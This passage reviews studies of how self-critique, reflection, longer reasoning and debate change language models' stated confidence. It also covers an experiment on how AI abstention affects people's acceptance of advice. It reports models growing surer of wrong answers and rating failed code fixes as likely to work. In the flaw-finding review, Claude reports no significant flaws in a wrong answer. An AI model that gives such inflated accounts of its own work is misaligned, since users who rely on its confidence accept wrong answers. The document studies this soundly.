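| Qwen-7B, grammar | 77.7% | 70.8% | 89.3% | 95.2% |
| Spark-13B, grammar | 61.9% | 67.4% | 91.6% | 92.0% |

Four of the five rows show false certainty. On grammar, GPT-4 Turbo went from slightly underconfident to 5 points overconfident. On law, it was overconfident by 52 points before reflection and 58 after. Even if it had given every right law answer 100% confidence, its wrong ones would still have averaged about 88% after reflection. Qwen-7B became surer while its accuracy fell by 7 points. The averages leave out replies that gave confidence in words, which Zhao and colleagues put at 10% to 20% of GPT-4's replies.

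The format of the test may explain part of the rise in confidence. GPT-4 Turbo received the instructions for every step in one prompt and gave all its answers and confidence figures in one reply. In runs where the last step contained the right answer, accuracy on the law questions was as high as 74% at the first step, because the model had already read the hint. A model asked to report its confidence several times may simply write a rising series. In one reply, GPT-4 gave its confidence as "high", "very high" and "extremely high". The model had also usually settled on its answer by then, and stated confidence tends to depend more on how committed a model is to its answer than on whether the answer is right.

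#### When the first step gave no definite answer

The apparent exception in the table is Spark-13B, a model from the Chinese company iFLYTEK, whose first-step accuracy is based on very few answers. The open models often failed to give a definite answer at first. Zhao and colleagues published a score that combines accuracy with the share of questions that received a definite answer, so that share can be calculated. After reflection, it rose from about 6% to 98% for Spark, but fell from 65% to 54% for Qwen and from 80% to 68% for Llama.

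Almost all of Spark's final answers therefore replaced a reply that had given none. About 67% of these final answers were right, but Spark's stated confidence averaged 92%, which suggests overconfidence of about 25 points. This experiment comes closer than most to measuring confidence in converted answers. However, the earlier replies were not necessarily versions of "I don't know". In one example, GPT-3.5 narrowed the question to two options in the first step and picked one in the second. Spark may also have postponed its answer because the prompt had announced another step.

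#### Learning that reviews end in more confidence

Zhao and colleagues then trained the three open models on GPT-4 Turbo replies that stayed right or corrected a mistake without lowering the stated confidence. Training made the models much more accurate. For example, Qwen's first answers on grammar went from 77.7% to 91.2% right.

But reflection now raised Qwen's confidence from 89.4% to 94.7% without changing its accuracy. On grammar topics outside the training set, its accuracy went from 78.3% to 78.5% and its confidence from 89.5% to 94.8%. The other two models behaved similarly. The selection rule probably contributed to this, since the training examples never included a review that ended in more doubt. A developer who wants reviews to expose errors would have to include such examples.

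### Asking a model to critique its confidence

Zhao and colleagues asked models to reflect on their answers. Zong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CritiCal*, asked them to critique their confidence as well. They prompted the model to look again at the question, its reasoning and any gaps or ambiguities, then revise both its answer and its confidence. They compared this with training a model on critiques by GPT-4o.

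The table shows calibration error, where 0 is perfect. ComparisonQA tests recall of single facts, StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, and MATH-Perturb contains altered maths problems.

| Model and test | No critique | Prompted self-critique | Trained on critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ComparisonQA | 0.195 | 0.238 | 0.194 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, StrategyQA | 0.226 | 0.238 | 0.179 |
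| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-Perturb | 0.609 | 0.610 | 0.588 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, ComparisonQA | 0.326 | 0.327 | 0.333 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, StrategyQA | 0.261 | 0.278 | 0.176 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH-Perturb | 0.480 | 0.516 | 0.432 |

Prompted self-critique raised the error in every row and never improved accuracy. Some of the differences are tiny. The published accuracies for Qwen imply that StrategyQA and MATH-Perturb had only about 230 test questions each, so an increase of 0.01 could easily be noise. When the researchers asked how uncertain the question was, instead of how sure the model was of its answer, self-critique lowered the error in three of the six cases, by at most 0.005.

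A higher calibration error can mean that a model became too sure or too doubtful, so Zong and colleagues tracked confidence over five rounds of critique. Llama's confidence fell on all three tests, while Qwen's rose. Confidence mostly stayed the same in two models distilled from DeepSeek R1, which reason at length before they answer. Accuracy did not improve notably, so Qwen's rise counts as false certainty, but Llama's fall shows that the same prompt can have the opposite effect on another model. Averaged over the four models, repeated critique made calibration worse on factual questions and slightly better on maths, where a model has steps it can check.

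Huang, Li and Liu (2025) also found in *Beyond Accuracy* that repeated self-improvement can make a model systematically overconfident, with calibration error rising steadily from round to round. Of the remedies they compared, correcting the confidence figures at every round worked best.

#### What training on critiques added

In the *CritiCal* training, GPT-4o received the model's answer, its stated confidence and a reference solution, and explained whether the confidence was too high or too low. The model then learned to write such critiques from about 2,000 examples. The trained model works without outside information, but its training used some, so this isn't strictly self-critique.

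The gains were largest on StrategyQA, where the error fell by about a fifth in Qwen and a third in the DeepSeek model, and both models also became more accurate. Training did not help on ComparisonQA, perhaps because an answer recalled from memory includes little reasoning to critique. On MATH-Perturb, Qwen's error was still 0.588 after training, so its confidence remained a very poor guide to whether its answers were right.

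### When the answer can't change

When a review can change both a model's answer and its confidence, the two effects are hard to separate. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the answer fixed. A reasoning model first answered a question and stated its confidence. In a new session, the same model received that answer and its reasoning, and rated how likely the answer was to be right. Because the answers don't change, any rise in average confidence comes without a rise in accuracy.

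They tried three prompts for the second session. One neutrally asked the model to think about the reasoning, and another told it to identify flaws. The third also asked for flaws but left out the original confidence figure so the model couldn't anchor on it.

On average, the neutral prompt made calibration slightly worse, while both fault-finding prompts improved it. The benefit was largest on SimpleQA, where the models got fewer than 40% of the questions right. On the easier StrategyQA, the third prompt slightly worsened calibration, possibly because it added doubt about answers that were mostly right.

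OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 became better calibrated, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's calibration got worse, and the share of its ratings between 90% and 95% nearly doubled. A chemistry question that both o3-mini and Claude got wrong shows the contrast.

| Confidence in a wrong answer | First session | Neutral review | Find flaws | Find flaws, earlier confidence hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 95% | 95% | 75% | 80% |
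| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

When told to find flaws, o3-mini noted that its reasoning had skipped steps in the chemical mechanism. Claude listed what the reasoning had got right and reported no significant flaws. Before the review, Claude was the best calibrated of the models, so it had less overconfidence to remove, but that doesn't explain why its confidence went up. Mei and colleagues suggest that the cause may be details of how Anthropic built the model, which aren't public.

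#### More reasoning about a wrong answer

The same study tested whether longer reasoning has a similar effect. On GPQA, raising reasoning effort from low to high improved accuracy by 10.8% and reduced calibration error by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, accuracy barely improved, and calibration error grew much more than accuracy did.

Mei and colleagues then looked only at questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort. Since all these answers are wrong, the calibration error equals the model's average confidence. With longer reasoning, that confidence rose by 7 percentage points in o3-mini and 2 points in Claude. This is the second kind of false certainty, greater confidence in wrong answers, although it came from longer reasoning and not from a separate review. It fits the finding that reflection mostly confirms first answers, because repeating a mistaken argument may increase the model's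 confidence in it.

### Confidence that climbs during a debate

A model's confidence can rise even when an opponent is arguing against it. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, had ten models debate six policy questions over three rounds. Each model privately rated its chance of winning from 0 to 100 after each of its speeches.

| Debate | First round | Last round |
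|---|---|---|
| Against a different model | 72.9% | 83.3% |
| Against a copy of itself | 64.1% | 75.2% |
| Against a copy, told the odds are exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% |

Only one side can win, so the two sides' estimates of their chances of winning should add up to 100%. When different models debated each other, both sides ended up claiming at least a 75% chance in 61.7% of debates. A stronger model could reasonably expect to beat a weaker one, but not an identical copy of itself, so the rise in the second row can't reflect better judgement about who was winning. Telling the models the odds corrected their average starting estimate, but their confidence still rose by 7 points.

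Unlike in self-critique, the models in these debates received new arguments from an opponent and had to defend an assigned side. But a model that justifies its answer during a review is in a similar position, because each round adds more text in favour of the answer.

#### The effect of seeing its own answer

A model may become surer of an answer merely because the conversation attributes it to the model. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* by asking Gemma 3 12B two-option questions about the latitude of cities. The model answered and then got a chance to change its mind. The second prompt sometimes showed its first answer and sometimes replaced it with "xx". The researchers calculated confidence from token probabilities instead of asking the model to state a figure.

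Averaged over all conditions, Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% of the time when it couldn't. Seeing the answer also raised its confidence in it. In one condition, the prompt mentioned an adviser but hid the adviser's answer, so Gemma had no new information, and it never changed its answer when the first one was visible. This condition is close to simply asking the model to reconsider, so the result suggests that ordinary self-critique starts with a bias towards the visible answer. Mei and colleagues' design may weaken this bias by attributing the answer to "the first model", although Claude's ratings still rose.

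### Prompts that ask for faults

If a model tends to defend its existing answer when reviewing it, a natural remedy is to ask what is wrong with the answer. *Could you be wrong* (Hills, 2025) proposes asking the question in its title after a model replies. The question comes from research on reducing bias in human decisions. In the paper's examples, models responded with possible errors and biases, contrary evidence and alternatives that they had left out of their first replies. These responses could help a reader decide what to check, but they don't show that the question separates right answers from wrong ones, because a model can also produce plausible objections to a right answer.

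*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested that separation on more recent models. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted 100 software tasks. Each model then reviewed its own proposed fixes in new sessions, where it could read the code but not run tests, and estimated the chance that each fix worked. One prompt asked whether the fix was correct, and the other told the model to search for bugs first.

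| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes that worked | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate, ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate, bug search | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Drop on fixes that worked | 11 points | 5 points | 8 points |
| Drop on fixes that failed | 12 points | 18 points | 16 points |
| AUROC, ordinary review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC, bug search | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

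All three models were less overconfident after searching for bugs, though their estimates were still at least 20 points too high. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the bug-search prompt lowered estimates for good and bad fixes equally. This improved calibration only because the original estimates were too high, and the prompt didn't better separate good fixes from bad ones, as measured by AUROC. A formula based on past results could do the same job. When Kaddour and colleagues adjusted the ordinary estimates this way, the calibration error fell to 0.01, compared with 0.30 after the bug search.

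For Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, estimates fell further on the fixes that failed than on those that worked, as they should if the critique is useful. In one task, a fix that failed had added a field to a list of data to fetch. The ordinary review found the fix plausible and gave it an 85% chance of working. The bug search gave it 25%, after finding that a later function would drop the field from the output. However, with only 22 working fixes from Gemini and 27 from Claude, neither model's improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.18 and 0.09).

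During these reviews, the model had access to the surrounding code, so it could find facts that the first attempt had missed. It can't do this when a question depends only on its memory. The search also cost $0.52 per task instead of $0.23.

#### Doubt that carries no information

The study also measured confidence while the models were still working. Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through a task to 17% three-quarters of the way through, below its true success rate of 27%. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.62 to 0.52, so its estimates had become almost useless for predicting which tasks would fail.

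Seeing the finished fix didn't clearly help the models predict whether it would work, either. In all three models, estimates made before any work began separated successes from failures slightly better than the ordinary reviews did, though the differences could be chance. One model gave a 45% chance of success beforehand because it was unsure of a technical name the fix would need. After reading a tidy-looking fix, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the fix failed.

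### Too much doubt under criticism

Criticism from someone else can lower a model's confidence more than it should. In the latitude experiment, Kumaran and colleagues told the model that another model had recommended one of the options, and stated how often that adviser was right. This makes it possible to calculate the correct response. Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the other option. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives

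(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

The model should therefore become 63% sure and keep its answer. If the adviser had agreed, the model should have become 90% sure. Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview gave opposing advice much more weight than supporting advice, and lost more confidence when opposed than the formula justifies. They also favored their own answers too strongly when those answers were visible to them.

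The researchers invented the adviser and chose its recommendations to suit each condition, so the experiment measured how models react to criticism, not whether the criticism was good. It also tested outside advice rather than self-critique, but it may help explain why the wording of a review request matters so much. A neutral request leaves the model with its own answer and a reason to defend it, while the model may treat "Are you sure?" as disagreement from the user.

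### What abstaining does to the reader's trust

A review that replaces abstentions with answers also changes what people see, and they may respond differently to an AI that always answers than to one that sometimes abstains. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a preregistered experiment with 455 participants. They made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. For each decision, they chose an option, saw the AI's advice and could then change their choice.

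One group received advice from the AI on every decision. The other group learned that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and on two decisions it displayed "No advice available." On the last two decisions, both groups received advice that differed from their first choice. The table shows how often they accepted it.

| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
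|---|---|---|
| High self-rated expertise (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Lower self-rated expertise (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Abstention made people who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance more willing to take advice. Other people became less willing, which could be chance, but the difference between the two effects was statistically significant. People's actual accuracy on the decisions didn't predict who would respond to abstention, so the response seems to depend on how expert they felt.

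The self-rated experts didn't report more confidence in the AI's advice when it sometimes abstained. Instead, abstention seems to have kept them paying attention to the advice. Among those whose first choice was wrong, both groups accepted advice at similar rates early on. Later, acceptance fell to 41.4% with constant advice but was 67.2% with abstentions. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this partly to mental effort, since these participants found the task less demanding when they had less advice to evaluate, but they estimate that this accounts for only about 2 of the 15 points.

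The AI abstained at random, so the result doesn't depend on it choosing the right moments to abstain. The experiment didn't involve self-critique or vary how confident the AI sounded, but it suggests that a system that turns all its abstentions into answers could lose the attention of people who feel able to judge those answers.

People who feel less able to judge face a different risk, that of accepting wrong answers. All the advice in the experiment was sound, so accepting it could do no harm, but the answers that replace "I don't know" after self-critique are often wrong. If people accepted these answers at the rates measured for the AI that always advised, those with lower self-rated expertise would adopt about 73 of every 100 wrong answers that contradicted their own choice, compared with 38 for self-rated experts.
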